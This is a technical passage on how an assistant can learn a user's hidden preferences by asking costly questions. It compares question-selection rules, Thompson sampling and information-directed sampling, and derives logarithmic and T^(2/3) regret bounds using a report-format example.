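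Ellis and colleagues also describe a rule from earlier work that looks at possible losses. For each pair of hypotheses with best actions $a_i$ and $a_j$, it computes

$$p(i)\,p(j)\,\bigl[r_i(a_i) - r_i(a_j) + r_j(a_j) - r_j(a_i)\bigr],$$

and the agent asks the user to compare the two best actions of the highest-scoring pair. With a uniform prior, the report assistant would again start with "A or C?", because confusing $\theta_1$ with $\theta_3$ is the costliest mistake. After one answer of "A", however, the two rules disagree. The loss-based rule moves on to "A or B?", since $\theta_3$ has become unlikely. The expected-information rule repeats "A or C?", which still offers three times as much information. Finding the best sequence of questions would require planning over every possible series of answers, which Ellis and colleagues call intractable, so both rules look only one question ahead.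 Their own method lets the designer choose a measure of how similarly two rewards behave, and it picks the question that should leave the most similar rewards in the posterior. They report improvements of up to 85% over the expected-information rule in learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

Looking one question ahead is riskier if the agent values a question only by its immediate effect on the decision. The knowledge gradient, a rule that Russo and Van Roy examine, scores an observation by how much it should raise the expected reward of the best action in the next round. Suppose the assistant has ruled out $\theta_3$ and gives $\theta_1$ a probability of 0.1. Format B is then the best choice, and A would become better only if the probability of $\theta_1$ rose above 0.4. A single answer of "A" to "A or B?" raises it to 0.15, and it takes four in a row to change the decision. The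 knowledge gradient is therefore zero for every question, and the assistant never asks again, even over a very long horizon. If $\theta_1$ is true, it loses 0.3 in every remaining round. Expected information stays positive here because it includes evidence that becomes useful only when combined with later answers.

### Why Thompson sampling never asks

These scores rank the questions but don't determine whether to ask one at all. Standard bandit algorithms similarly choose between gathering information and collecting reward, and Jeon and Van Roy tested whether these algorithms still work when the reward is hidden.

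In the test problem, pulling arm $a$ gives an outcome of 1 with unknown probability $\phi_a$ and 0 otherwise. The user values an outcome of 1 at $\theta_a$ and an outcome of 0 at $1-\theta_a$. The agent sees the outcome but not its value. It can also ask about an arm and receive a yes with probability $\theta_a$, but each question gives a reward of $-1$. Initially, $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

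Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. This works well in an ordinary bandit, because an action that might be best is also worth trying. In Jeon and Van Roy's problem, asking a question always gives a reward of $-1$, while pulling any arm gives an average reward of at least 0, so asking is not the best action under any hypothesis and the agent never asks. Without answers, it doesn't learn whether the user prefers a 1 or a 0 from any arm, so every arm keeps an expected reward of one half and regret grows linearly. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which take the action with the highest plausible reward, fail for the same reason.

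The report assistant would do no better. Under Thompson sampling it would choose each format a third of the time indefinitely, losing a third of a point per round if $\theta_1$ or $\theta_3$ is true. The same difficulty arises in many problems of partial monitoring, the general theory of decisions in which what the learner observes may differ from the reward it earns. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) notes that neither Thompson sampling nor optimism can guarantee sublinear regret on every problem in this class.

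A simple remedy is to set aside the first $\tau$ rounds for learning. In those rounds, Jeon and Van Roy's "explore then exploit" agent chooses whichever arm or question it has tried least. Afterward, it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that its regret is also linear in $T$ for any fixed $\tau$, since it never corrects a mistaken choice.

This proof assumes that $\tau$ does not depend on the horizon. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) reports that earlier methods with forced exploration reach a worst-case rate of $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, whenever the available observations are enough to identify the best action. With a finite list and a positive gap, a number of questions proportional to $\ln T$ is enough, as the proof of logarithmic regret will show.

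### Weighing information against regret

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, makes asking compete directly with acting. In each round the agent chooses a probability for each possible action or question so as to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret in this round})^2}{\text{expected information from this round}}.$$

Russo and Van Roy count information about the best action, while Jeon and Van Roy count information about all the unknown parameters. In the three-format example the two amounts are equal, because each hypothesis has a different best format.

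The minimisation can be worked out by hand for the report assistant. Let $a$ be the expected regret of the best format under the current posterior. Acting provides no information, and all questions cost the same $c$, so the assistant should mix that format with the single most informative question. If it asks with probability $x$ and the question has expected information $I$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\bigl(a + (c-a)x\bigr)^2}{I\,x},$$

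which is smallest at $x = a/(c-a)$, or at $x = 1$ if $a$ is at least $c/2$. With a uniform prior, format B has an expected regret of 0.233 and $c = 0.5$, so the assistant asks "A or C?" with probability 0.875. When $\theta_3$ is out and $\theta_1$ has a probability of 0.1, $a$ is 0.03 and the assistant still asks about 6% of the time, in the same situation where the knowledge gradient stops for good. As the posterior settles on one format, $a$ approaches zero and questions become rare.

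The amount of information $I$ affects which question the assistant asks but not how often it asks. A user who gives nearly random answers therefore gets as many questions at first as one who gives reliable answers, and keeps getting them for longer.

For their own problem, Jeon and Van Roy prove that information-directed sampling has regret of at most

$$\sqrt{33 \ln(4T)}\;|\mathcal{A}|^{3/4}\;T^{3/4},$$

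where $|\mathcal{A}|$ counts arms and questions together. The bound is sublinear, but its constants are large. With 16 arms and 16 questions, it doesn't fall below $2T$, the most that any agent could lose, until $T$ is about a billion.

One reason for the slow rate is that their parameters are continuous. After $n$ answers about an arm, the next one provides only between $1/(4n)$ and $1/(2n)$ nats of information, though it carries the same penalty as the first. With a finite list of candidate rewards, each answer to "A or B?" moves the log odds between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ by the same average amount, however many answers came before.

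Jeon and Van Roy also ran a simulation with 16 arms, averaged over 10 randomly drawn problems. They compared information-directed sampling with two agents that explored for 3,200 and 16,000 steps, trying each arm and each question 100 and 500 times respectively. Half of those steps were questions, so asking added at least 1,600 and 8,000 to the agents' regret. The exploring agents still often failed to identify the best arm, and their regret kept growing linearly, while regret under information-directed sampling grew roughly like $\sqrt{T}$.

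On this evidence, Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true rate is of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$, as in an ordinary bandit. Ten problems of a single size over a limited horizon are weak support for a claim about all large $T$, and the conjecture still appears to be open. Kirschner and colleagues show that information-directed sampling comes close to the best possible worst-case rate in every linear partial monitoring problem with finitely many actions. When gaining information adds a fixed amount of regret, as asking a question does here, that rate is $T^{2/3}$. This makes a $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee for every possible user unlikely, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because Jeon and Van Roy average regret over the prior and very hard cases may be rare.

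### When fewer questions mean more regret

Minimizing regret doesn't always mean asking the fewest questions. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) distinguishes two ways of collecting human comparisons for a language model. If the responses go to real users, every poor response is a loss, so cumulative regret is the right measure. If annotators judge the responses during development, the quality of those responses doesn't matter, and the aim is to use as few labels as possible.

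Brukhim and colleagues prove that finding the best action and keeping regret low can be incompatible aims in a bandit. In their construction, which they call an "information lock", one group of actions has rewards that reveal which action is best, but these actions earn much less than the best one. Finding the best action with probability 3/4 takes between $d$ and $80d$ tries. Any algorithm that finds it with that probability within $T$ tries has regret of at least $d/128$ on some problem in the class. A standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which isn't required to find the best action by then, has regret of at most $8\sqrt{2T\log T}$. The theorem is about growth rates, and even when $T$ is as small as $d$, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound only once $d$ is in the tens of millions.

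In the finite-list model every question has the same cost, so this conflict doesn't arise, but it returns if costs differ. Suppose the assistant could also interview the user at a cost of 2 and gain 0.2 nats for separating $\theta_1$ from $\theta_2$. It would need fewer interviews than "A or B?" questions to separate them, but the cost per nat would be 10, compared with about 4 for the simple comparison. An assistant minimising regret should therefore choose the comparison.

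### Comparisons that teach the agent too little

Some algorithms for training language models ask for a comparison in every round and still learn very slowly, because they compare the wrong pairs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses optimistic methods, which favour responses whose rewards are uncertain but might be high. One of them, VPO, draws both responses in a comparison from its current policy.

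The paper's first example has three responses. The best, $a_0$, has reward 1, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ have reward 0. VPO measures uncertainty relative to a fixed calibration policy, which in the simplest case always gives $a_0$. If the first comparison leaves out $a_0$, the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$ relative to $a_0$ remain very uncertain. Optimism then makes both attractive, so VPO keeps comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$, which reveals nothing about how either compares with $a_0$.

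With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 0.5 in every round from the second up to round $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original model. This lasts about 11,000 rounds when $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10 and more than 240 million when it is 20.

Li and Yan show that comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference policy, roughly as the related methods XPO and SELM do, fails as a repair if the reference policy is poor. In their second example, the reference nearly always gives a response with reward 0, while the two good responses have rewards of $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$. Both good responses beat the reference almost every time, so the answers barely distinguish between them. The question "A or C?" had the same weakness with the decisive user in the report example.

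Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy. The comparison response improves along with the policy, so the agent keeps asking about responses that could still be the best. For a bandit with a finite set of responses, they prove regret of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ under an assumption about how far the reference policy departs from human preferences. The bound is close to $\sqrt{T}$ for the small values of $\beta$ common in practice, and it does not depend exponentially on the other parameters.

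The failures come from the choice of pairs, since comparisons themselves can be informative. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed (2026) proves a regret bound for general classes of reward functions under the Bradley-Terry model and concludes that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly.

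## Deciding when to stop asking: the proof of logarithmic regret

Even with a good question, the agent has to decide how many answers are enough. In the simplest plan, the agent fixes the number of questions in advance, asks them all at the start and never asks again. If the answer gap is positive, the regret of this plan grows only logarithmically in $T$.

### Asking a fixed number of questions

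The agent picks a query $q$ with two possible answers and an answer gap $g > 0$. It asks this query $n$ times and records $\hat p$, the fraction of times the user gave the first answer. Then it finds the hypothesis whose predicted probability $p_i(q)$ is nearest to $\hat p$, and takes that hypothesis's best action in every remaining round.

Let $p^*$ be the probability of the first answer under the true hypothesis, and suppose $\hat p$ is less than $g/2$ from $p^*$. The chosen hypothesis predicts a probability at least as close to $\hat p$ as $p^*$ is, so its prediction is less than $g$ from $p^*$. By the definition of the answer gap, any hypothesis with a different best action from the true one predicts a probability at least $g$ from $p^*$. The chosen hypothesis therefore has the right best action, even if it isn't the true one. The agent can choose the wrong action only when $\hat p$ is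 $g/2$ or more from $p^*$.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Jamieson and Jain prove, limits how often that happens. For $n$ independent answers, the chance that $\hat p$ misses $p^*$ by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting $\varepsilon = g/2$ gives

$$P(\text{wrong action}) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n g^2}{2}\right).$$

This is at most $1/T$ once

$$n \ge \frac{2}{g^2}\ln(2T).$$

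Asking costs $cn$. A wrong action loses at most 1 per round, or $T$ over the whole horizon, and the agent settles on one with probability at most $1/T$. Mistakes therefore add at most 1 to the expected regret:

$$R(T) \le cn + 1 \le \frac{2c}{g^2}\ln(2T) + c + 1.$$

The extra $c$ allows for rounding $n$ up to a whole number. The bound holds whichever hypothesis on the list is true. The number of hypotheses doesn't appear in the bound, but a long list can still make it large. If the hypotheses recommend $K$ different actions, $g$ is at most $1/(K-1)$, so the number of questions grows at least as fast as $(K-1)^2$.

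The table applies the formula with $c = 0.5$.

| Answer gap $g$ | Questions, $T$ = 10,000 | Cost | Questions, $T$ = 1,000,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 496 | 248 | 726 | 363 |
| 0.1 | 1,981 | 991 | 2,902 | 1,451 |
| 0.02 | 49,518 | not possible | 72,544 | 36,272 |

The first row describes the report assistant asking "A or C?". Over 10,000 rounds its regret is at most 249, whereas always choosing format B could lose 4,000. Making the horizon a hundred times longer adds only 230 questions. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions. With a gap of 0.02 and 10,000 rounds, the plan needs almost five times as many questions as there are rounds.

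Hoeffding's inequality covers every possible pair of answer probabilities, so its bound is somewhat loose for any particular pair. A sharper version that uses the actual probabilities for "A or C?" reduces the number of questions from 496 to 397.

### Why the agent aims for an error probability of 1/T

The target of $1/T$ comes from balancing two costs. If the agent accepts an error probability of $\delta$, and a wrong action loses at most $L$ per round, its regret is at most about

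$$\frac{2c}{g^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} + \delta L T.$$

If $\delta$ stays fixed as the horizon grows, the second term grows linearly. For example, an assistant that accepts a 1% chance of error needs only 265 questions. With $L = 0.7$, its bound at 10,000 rounds is about 201, which is better than the 249 for a target of $1/T$. At a million rounds, however, its bound is about 7,130, compared with 364 for the $1/T$ target. A target stricter than $1/T$ is wasteful. At 10,000 rounds, a target of $1/T^2$ takes 956 questions, and the extra questions add 230 to the bound while removing an expected loss of less than 1.

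The bound is smallest at $\delta = 2c/(g^2 L T)$, which is about $36/T$ in the report example. This choice lowers the bound by about 65 at both horizons, so it improves the constant but not the rate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* uses a similar refinement for a two-armed bandit, with an error probability proportional to $1/(T\Delta^2)$.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A fixed plan has to be long enough for an unlucky run of answers, and it makes every user sit through the same number of questions. The agent can do better by checking the evidence after each answer. The likelihood ratio of $\theta_i$ against $\theta_j$ measures how much better $\theta_i$ has predicted the answers so far:

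$$\Lambda(i,j) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_t \mid q_t, \theta_i)}{P(y_t \mid q_t, \theta_j)}.$$

If the two hypotheses have equal prior probability, this ratio is also their posterior odds. We call two hypotheses rivals if they have different best actions. The agent stops asking as soon as some hypothesis has a likelihood ratio above $NT$ against each of its rivals, and takes that hypothesis's best action from then on.

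To stop on a wrong action, the agent must find a rival $\theta_j$ of the true hypothesis with $\Lambda(j, *) > NT$. When the true hypothesis generates the answers, the next answer multiplies this ratio by a factor whose average is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q, \theta^*)\,\frac{P(y \mid q, \theta_j)}{P(y \mid q, \theta^*)} = \sum_y P(y \mid q, \theta_j) = 1.$$

The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and quits on reaching $NT$ still has an average fortune of 1, so the chance of ever reaching $NT$ is at most $1/(NT)$. Jamieson and Jain prove this bound as a maximal inequality. There are at most $N-1$ rivals, so the total chance of a wrong action is less than $1/T$, even though the agent checks after every answer. Wald (1945) developed this kind of test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

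The length of the test depends on the information per answer, $D$, which is the average rise in the logarithm of the true hypothesis's ratio against a rival. Wald's identity says that this average rate also holds up to a random stopping time, so the expected number of answers is about

$$\frac{\ln(NT)}{D},$$

where $D$ is taken against the rival that the question separates least well. With three hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, $\ln(NT)$ is 10.3.

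| True hypothesis | Slowest rival to exclude | Information per answer to "A or C?" | Average answers, $T$ = 10,000 | Cost | Average answers, $T$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | 0.101 | 102 | 51 | 148 |
| $\theta_2$ | $\theta_1$ | 0.122 | 84 | 42 | 122 |
| $\theta_3$ | $\theta_2$ | 0.426 | 24 | 12 | 35 |

The true averages are a few answers higher, because the last answer usually pushes the ratio somewhat past the threshold. The number of questions also varies between users, with a standard deviation of about 40 under $\theta_1$. Even so, the average is at most about a fifth of the 248 questions that the fixed plan asks every user.

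The threshold depends only on $N$ and $T$, so the agent doesn't have to calculate $g$ beforehand. It asks fewer questions when the user's answers are easier to interpret. The agent does need the answer probabilities to compute the likelihood ratio.

For two hypotheses and one repeated question, this stopping rule is hard to improve. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) prove in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that any test with error rates no higher than those of a likelihood-ratio test needs at least as many observations on average under each hypothesis.

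Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, reviews a version in which a statistician incurs a small loss for each observation and a fixed loss for a wrong decision. As the loss per observation falls to zero, the best procedure stops when the posterior probability of error is of the same order as that loss. The average number of observations is then about the logarithm of one over the loss per observation, divided by $D$. Dividing all the losses in the report example by $T$ gives this problem, with a loss of $c/T$ per question and a fixed loss for a wrong format. Chernoff's logarithm becomes $\ln(T/c)$, which differs from $\ln T$ only by a constant.

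Chernoff also warns that the logarithm of a price depends on the units, so the price should first be divided by the loss from a wrong decision. If a wrong format loses very little per round, this ratio is high and the assistant should stop asking earlier.

The rule depends on the horizon $T$, but an agent that doesn't know $T$ can start with a short guess and double it each time that many rounds have passed. At each doubling, the agent keeps all its old answers, raises the threshold, and resumes asking if the evidence no longer meets it. Mistakes then add at most about 1 to the expected regret per doubling, or roughly 14 over 10,000 rounds, so regret remains logarithmic.

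### When no single question separates every pair

Sometimes no single question separates every pair of hypotheses. For example, "A or B?" does not separate $\theta_2$ from $\theta_3$. The agent then needs a set of $M$ questions such that the predictions of any two hypotheses differ by at least $g$ on at least one question. It asks each question $n$ times and discards every hypothesis whose prediction differs from the observed frequency by $g/2$ or more on any question.

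By Hoeffding's inequality, the true hypothesis survives all $M$ checks except with probability at most $2M e^{-ng^2/2}$. If it survives, every other survivor is within $g$ of it on every question, so no survivor can be its rival. The agent may pick any of them. Setting the error probability to $1/T$ gives

$$n = \frac{2}{g^2}\ln(2MT), \qquad R(T) \le cMn + 1,$$

with $n$ rounded up. Regret is still logarithmic in $T$, but it now grows with the number of questions in the set.

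In the report example, the pair "A or B?" and "A or C?" has a gap of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for "A or C?" alone. Asking both questions equally often takes 340 answers per question, or 680 in all. This is more than the original 496, so the larger gap does not make up for the extra question. But "A or C?" now has to separate only $\theta_3$ from the others, where its gap is 0.45, so 105 answers are enough for it and the total falls to 445.

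The sequential rule extends more easily. The likelihood ratio multiplies the evidence from different questions, and the fair-game argument still holds if the agent chooses each question in light of earlier answers. Chernoff's rule for choosing is to treat the currently most likely hypothesis as true and use the mix of questions that provides the most information against its hardest rival. For the report assistant, the best mixes are:

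- Under $\theta_1$, always ask "A or B?", which provides 0.127 nats per answer against both rivals.
- Under $\theta_2$, ask "A or B?" about 73% of the time and "A or C?" the rest. "A or B?" is slightly better at excluding $\theta_1$ but can't exclude $\theta_3$ at all.
- Under $\theta_3$, ask "B or C?" about 85% of the time and "A or C?" the rest.

Dividing $\ln(NT)$ by the resulting information gives about 81, 81 and 23 answers at 10,000 rounds, compared with 102, 84 and 24 when asking only "A or C?". These estimates leave out the early answers, when a wrong hypothesis may appear most likely.

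Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, credits Chernoff with proving that this procedure is asymptotically optimal for a finite list, and extends the result to infinite lists. In the finite case, any procedure that does asymptotically better under one hypothesis must do worse by an order of magnitude under another. If the questions have different costs, Chernoff's criterion becomes information per unit of cost. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing* (2013) proposes an asymptotically optimal test for arbitrary costs.

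The expected-information rule lacks this guarantee except in certain symmetric problems. However, Chernoff reports simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot in which a closely related rule needed fewer observations than his own. One problem was to match three known averages to three populations, and the tests stopped at an error rate of about 5%. Chernoff's rule relies too heavily on its first estimate, so a few misleading answers can lead it to ask mostly uninformative questions. An assistant with a short horizon might therefore do better to start with the expected-information rule and switch to Chernoff's once one hypothesis is much more likely than the others.

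### Why some questions are unavoidable

The plans so far show that a number of questions proportional to $\ln T$ is enough. To show that an agent needs that many, take two hypotheses, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, each with a single best action that is wrong under the other. Let $m$ be the smaller of the query cost $c$ and the value gap $\Delta$. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the agent's regret under $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and let $E$ be the event that it takes the best action for $\theta_1$ in fewer than half of the $T$ rounds.

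If $\theta_1$ is true and $E$ happens, the agent loses at least $m$ in more than half of the rounds, because it is either asking or acting wrongly. If $\theta_2$ is true and $E$ does not happen, it takes a wrong action in at least half of the rounds. So

$$R_1 \ge \frac{mT}{2}\,P_1(E), \qquad R_2 \ge \frac{mT}{2}\,P_2(\text{not } E).$$

For low regret under both hypotheses, the agent has to make $E$ rare under $\theta_1$ and common under $\theta_2$. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality limits how far it can do this. For any event $E$,

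$$P_1(E) + P_2(\text{not } E) \ge \tfrac12\, e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P_1, P_2)},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(P_1, P_2)$ is the information in everything the agent observes over the whole horizon. Jamieson and Jain prove this inequality, and they also show how to compute the exponent when an agent chooses what to observe. Its own choices cancel out, because after the same observations it would choose the same way under either hypothesis. Only the answers count. If $D$ is the most information any single question provides for telling $\theta_1$ from $\theta_2$, and $\mathbb{E}_1[Q]$ is the expected number of questions when $\theta_1$ is true, then the exponent is at most $D\,\mathbb{E}_1[Q]$. Adding the two regrets gives

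$$R_1 + R_2 \ge \frac{mT}{4}\,e^{-D\,\mathbb{E}_1[Q]},$$

and solving for the number of questions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_1[Q] \ge \frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{mT}{4(R_1 + R_2)}.$$

Suppose the report assistant has only $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ on its list. Then $m = 0.2$, and the best question, "A or B?", provides $D = 0.127$. If the assistant asks 20 questions on average under $\theta_1$, regardless of the horizon $T$, its regrets under $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ add up to at least $0.0039T$. Over a million rounds the sum is at least about 3,950, so at least one of the two users loses 1,970 or more.

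For regret to grow more slowly than every power of $T$ under both hypotheses, the expected number of questions must be at least $\ln T / D$, up to terms that grow more slowly than $\ln T$. Each question adds $c$ to regret, so regret under $\theta_1$ is at least about $(c/D)\ln T$. The sequential rule's regret grows at this rate, with the same constant, if it uses the best question. With "A or B?", multiplying the horizon by ten adds about 18 to both the lower bound on the number of questions and the number the rule asks.

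The condition that regret be small under both hypotheses is essential. An assistant that always chooses format A never asks anything and has zero regret under $\theta_1$, but it loses 0.2 in every round under $\theta_2$.

Lattimore and Munos prove a similar trade-off for the company that may buy advertising, which learns nothing while it doesn't advertise. If the company's regret stays bounded when the advertising is profitable, then its regret when the advertising loses money grows at least like $\ln T/(8\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in return and the noise has unit variance. If its regret grows more slowly than $\ln T$ when the advertising loses money, then its regret grows linearly when the advertising is profitable.

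The classical lower bound for ordinary bandits comes from Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. They study how to sample from several populations to maximize the expected sum of the observations. Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam (1989), in *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled i.i.d. processes*, treat problems with a known, finite set of possible parameters, like the list of hypotheses here. Lattimore and Munos describe how Graves and Lai later extended this theory to continuous parameters and to problems in which actions change the state of the world.

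In this line of work, the best possible regret is a constant times $\ln T$, where the constant is the solution to an optimisation problem. For an agent that learns only from questions, the problem is to find the set of questions that adds the least regret while providing $\ln T$ nats of evidence against every rival of the true hypothesis. Chernoff's mixes solve this problem when every question adds the same regret.

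### Free answers make regret constant

The logarithm appears because the agent pays for its answers. Suppose instead that the user answers "A or C?" at the end of every round at no cost, while the assistant keeps working. In each round it takes the best action of the hypothesis nearest the frequency observed so far. After $t$ answers, the chance of a wrong action is at most $2e^{-tg^2/2}$, and these chances add up to

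$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2e^{-tg^2/2} = \frac{2}{e^{g^2/2} - 1} < \frac{4}{g^2}.$$

The assistant plays the first round with no evidence. With $g = 0.2$, the expected number of wrong rounds after that is below 100. Each wrong round adds at most 0.7 to the regret, so the expected total is below 71 at any horizon. If asking questions adds regret, the agent must eventually stop, and its probability of error then no longer falls. It therefore needs to bring that probability down to about $1/T$ before stopping, which takes $\ln T$ questions. If asking adds no regret, the agent can keep learning and will probably correct a mistake later, so it never has to gather enough evidence for the whole horizon at once.

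This is also why bounded regret is possible in some bandit problems. Lattimore and Munos prove it for problems where the best arm's rewards are enough to show that it is the best. Their algorithm pulls inferior arms at most about $\ln T$ times, so in nearly every round it pulls the best arm and gains evidence without adding regret. Errors then become rare enough for their sum to stay finite. Agrawal and colleagues had used essentially the same condition for a finite set of parameters.

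An algorithm can miss this opportunity by exploring too regularly. *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* points out that many algorithms designed to reach the best logarithmic constant keep trying every arm on a schedule that never ends. Their regret is unbounded even in problems where bounded regret is possible. An assistant that scheduled paid questions indefinitely, even at longer and longer intervals, would have the same problem when free feedback was available.

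Free answers need to arrive fairly often to be useful. If the user comments on only 1% of reports, the bound on the number of wrong rounds rises to about 10,100, and the regret bound to about 7,070. The regret bound is still constant in $T$, but it is much higher than the fixed plan's 363 at a million rounds. The assistant would do better to ask questions at the start and use the occasional comments to catch any remaining error. Online training of language models from preferences can have constant regret for a related reason, since comparisons arrive throughout training.

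### When the bound contains 1/g² and when it contains 1/Δ

The fixed plan has regret of order $(c/g^2)\ln T$, whereas textbook bounds for bandits usually contain $(1/\Delta)\ln T$. For two arms with unit-variance noise, for example, Jamieson and Jain derive a bound of

$$\Delta + \frac{8}{\Delta}\ln(4T).$$

Both proofs need a number of observations proportional to the inverse square of a gap. In a bandit, trying the worse arm adds only $\Delta$ to the regret, which cancels one factor of $1/\Delta$. A question to the user adds $c$ however close the two actions are, so the regret from asking still grows with the inverse square of its gap.

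In the earlier two-hypothesis list, A and B have rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, or the reverse, so both gaps are 0.01 under the linear link. At a million rounds the fixed plan needs about 290,000 questions, which add about 145,000 to the regret if $c = 0.5$. Choosing between A and B at random and never asking would give an average regret of only 5,000.

Suppose the assistant could instead ask by preparing both versions and letting the user keep the preferred one. Ignoring the extra work, the user would lose at most about 0.005 in such a round, because the worse version is only 0.01 worse and the user keeps it slightly less than half the time. The same questions would then cost about 1,450, and asking would be worthwhile. In general, if a question costs $\kappa\Delta$ for some constant $\kappa$, and the answer gap equals the value gap, the leading term of the bound becomes

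$$\frac{2\kappa\Delta}{\Delta^2}\ln(2T) = \frac{2\kappa}{\Delta}\ln(2T).$$

The bound for a fixed query cost doesn't contain the value gap, so it can stay small even when the value gap is tiny, as long as some question has a large answer gap. In the list with $\theta_4$ and $\theta_5$, A and B differ by only 0.01, but "A or C?" has an answer gap of 0.205. The fixed plan needs 472 questions for 10,000 rounds, at a total cost of 236, and 691 questions for a million rounds, at a total cost of 346.

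But the value gap still determines whether asking is worthwhile. In that list, an agent that chooses between A and B without asking loses at most 0.01 per round. Over 10,000 rounds that is at most 100, less than half of what it would lose by asking. Over a million rounds the loss could reach 10,000, and asking is clearly better.

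## What to do when the gap is small or unknown

As the gap shrinks to zero, the fixed plan's regret bound of $(2c/g^2)\ln(2T)$ grows without limit. With 10,000 rounds, the plan is too long to finish once the gap is below 0.044. But if the value gap shrinks too, a wrong action loses the user less reward, and a sensible agent can have much lower regret than this bound.

### The hardest gap

Take the earlier list of two hypotheses that disagree only on whether A or B is better, and let the difference in reward be $\Delta$. With the linear link, the answer gap is then $\Delta$ too. An agent that never asks and picks at random loses $\Delta T/2$ on average. An agent that asks until it is nearly certain loses about $c \ln(T)/\Delta^2$. Leaving out constant factors, the better of these two plans has regret of about

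$$\min\left(\Delta T,\; \frac{c \ln T}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

The first term rises with $\Delta$ and the second falls, so their minimum is largest where they are equal, at $\Delta = (c \ln T/T)^{1/3}$. This gives a worst-case regret bound of $(c\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, which holds for any gap.

The agent can remove the logarithm by accepting more errors when errors add little regret. The table gives approximate figures for an agent that follows the majority of the user's answers, with $T = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.5$. The third and fourth columns assume that the agent knows the gap and picks the best number of questions for that gap.

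| Gap $\Delta$ | Regret from choosing at random | Best number of questions | Regret with that number | Regret with 141 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 115 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 98 | 151 |
| 0.05 | 250 | 85 | 202 | 207 |
| 0.06 | 300 | 133 | 211 | 211 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 205 | 176 | 185 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 130 | 86 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 35 | 21 | 71 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the hardest gap is about 0.06. The user then gives the right answer only 53% of the time, but repeating a wrong action still loses enough reward to matter. With a gap of 0.01 the agent shouldn't ask, and with a gap of 0.5 it needs only 35 answers.

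The gap that produces the most regret depends on the horizon. At a million rounds it is about 0.014, with regret of about 4,600, while a gap of 0.06 gives only about 1,220. For any fixed positive gap, regret eventually grows logarithmically. The $T^{2/3}$ rate applies when the gap is chosen separately for each horizon to make regret as large as possible.

### Why no agent can beat this rate

The inequality behind the logarithmic lower bound also shows that every agent faces the $T^{2/3}$ rate. For this list it reads

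$$R_1 + R_2 \ge \frac{\Delta T}{4}\,e^{-D\,\mathbb{E}_1[Q]},$$

provided that $\Delta$ is no larger than $c$, and the information per answer $D$ is about $2\Delta^2$. Set $\Delta = T^{-1/3}$. If the agent asks at least $T^{2/3}$ questions on average under $\theta_1$, they add at least $cT^{2/3}$ to its regret. If it asks fewer, the exponent is no lower than about $-2$, and the two regrets add up to at least about $0.034\,T^{2/3}$. Either way, at least one of the two users loses an amount of order $T^{2/3}$. The constant is weak, since at 10,000 rounds this guarantees a loss of only about 8, compared with 211 in the table.

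Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with costly reward observations*, study the same trade-off for an agent that must pay $c$ each time it observes a reward, as in content moderation, where accurate labels are expensive. They prove a lower bound of order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and give an algorithm that matches it. *Multi-armed Bandits with Cost Subsidy* (2020) reaches the same $T^{2/3}$ rate for a learner that wants the cheapest arm whose reward is good enough. In that setting, detecting a difference of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and ignoring it loses up to $T\varepsilon$. These are of the same size at $\varepsilon = T^{-1/3}$, where both are of order $T^{2/3}$.

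The rate improves if each question adds regret of only $\kappa\Delta$, proportional to the gap, as when the assistant prepares both versions of a report and the user keeps one. The second term in the minimum then becomes $\kappa \ln(T)/\Delta$. The two terms are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{\kappa \ln T/T}$, which gives a worst-case regret of $\sqrt{\kappa T \ln T}$. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* does this calculation for a two-armed bandit, in which trying the worse arm loses only $\Delta$. A learner that knows the gap and uses it to set its error probability has regret of at most $\Delta + 2.5\sqrt{T}$, without the logarithm.

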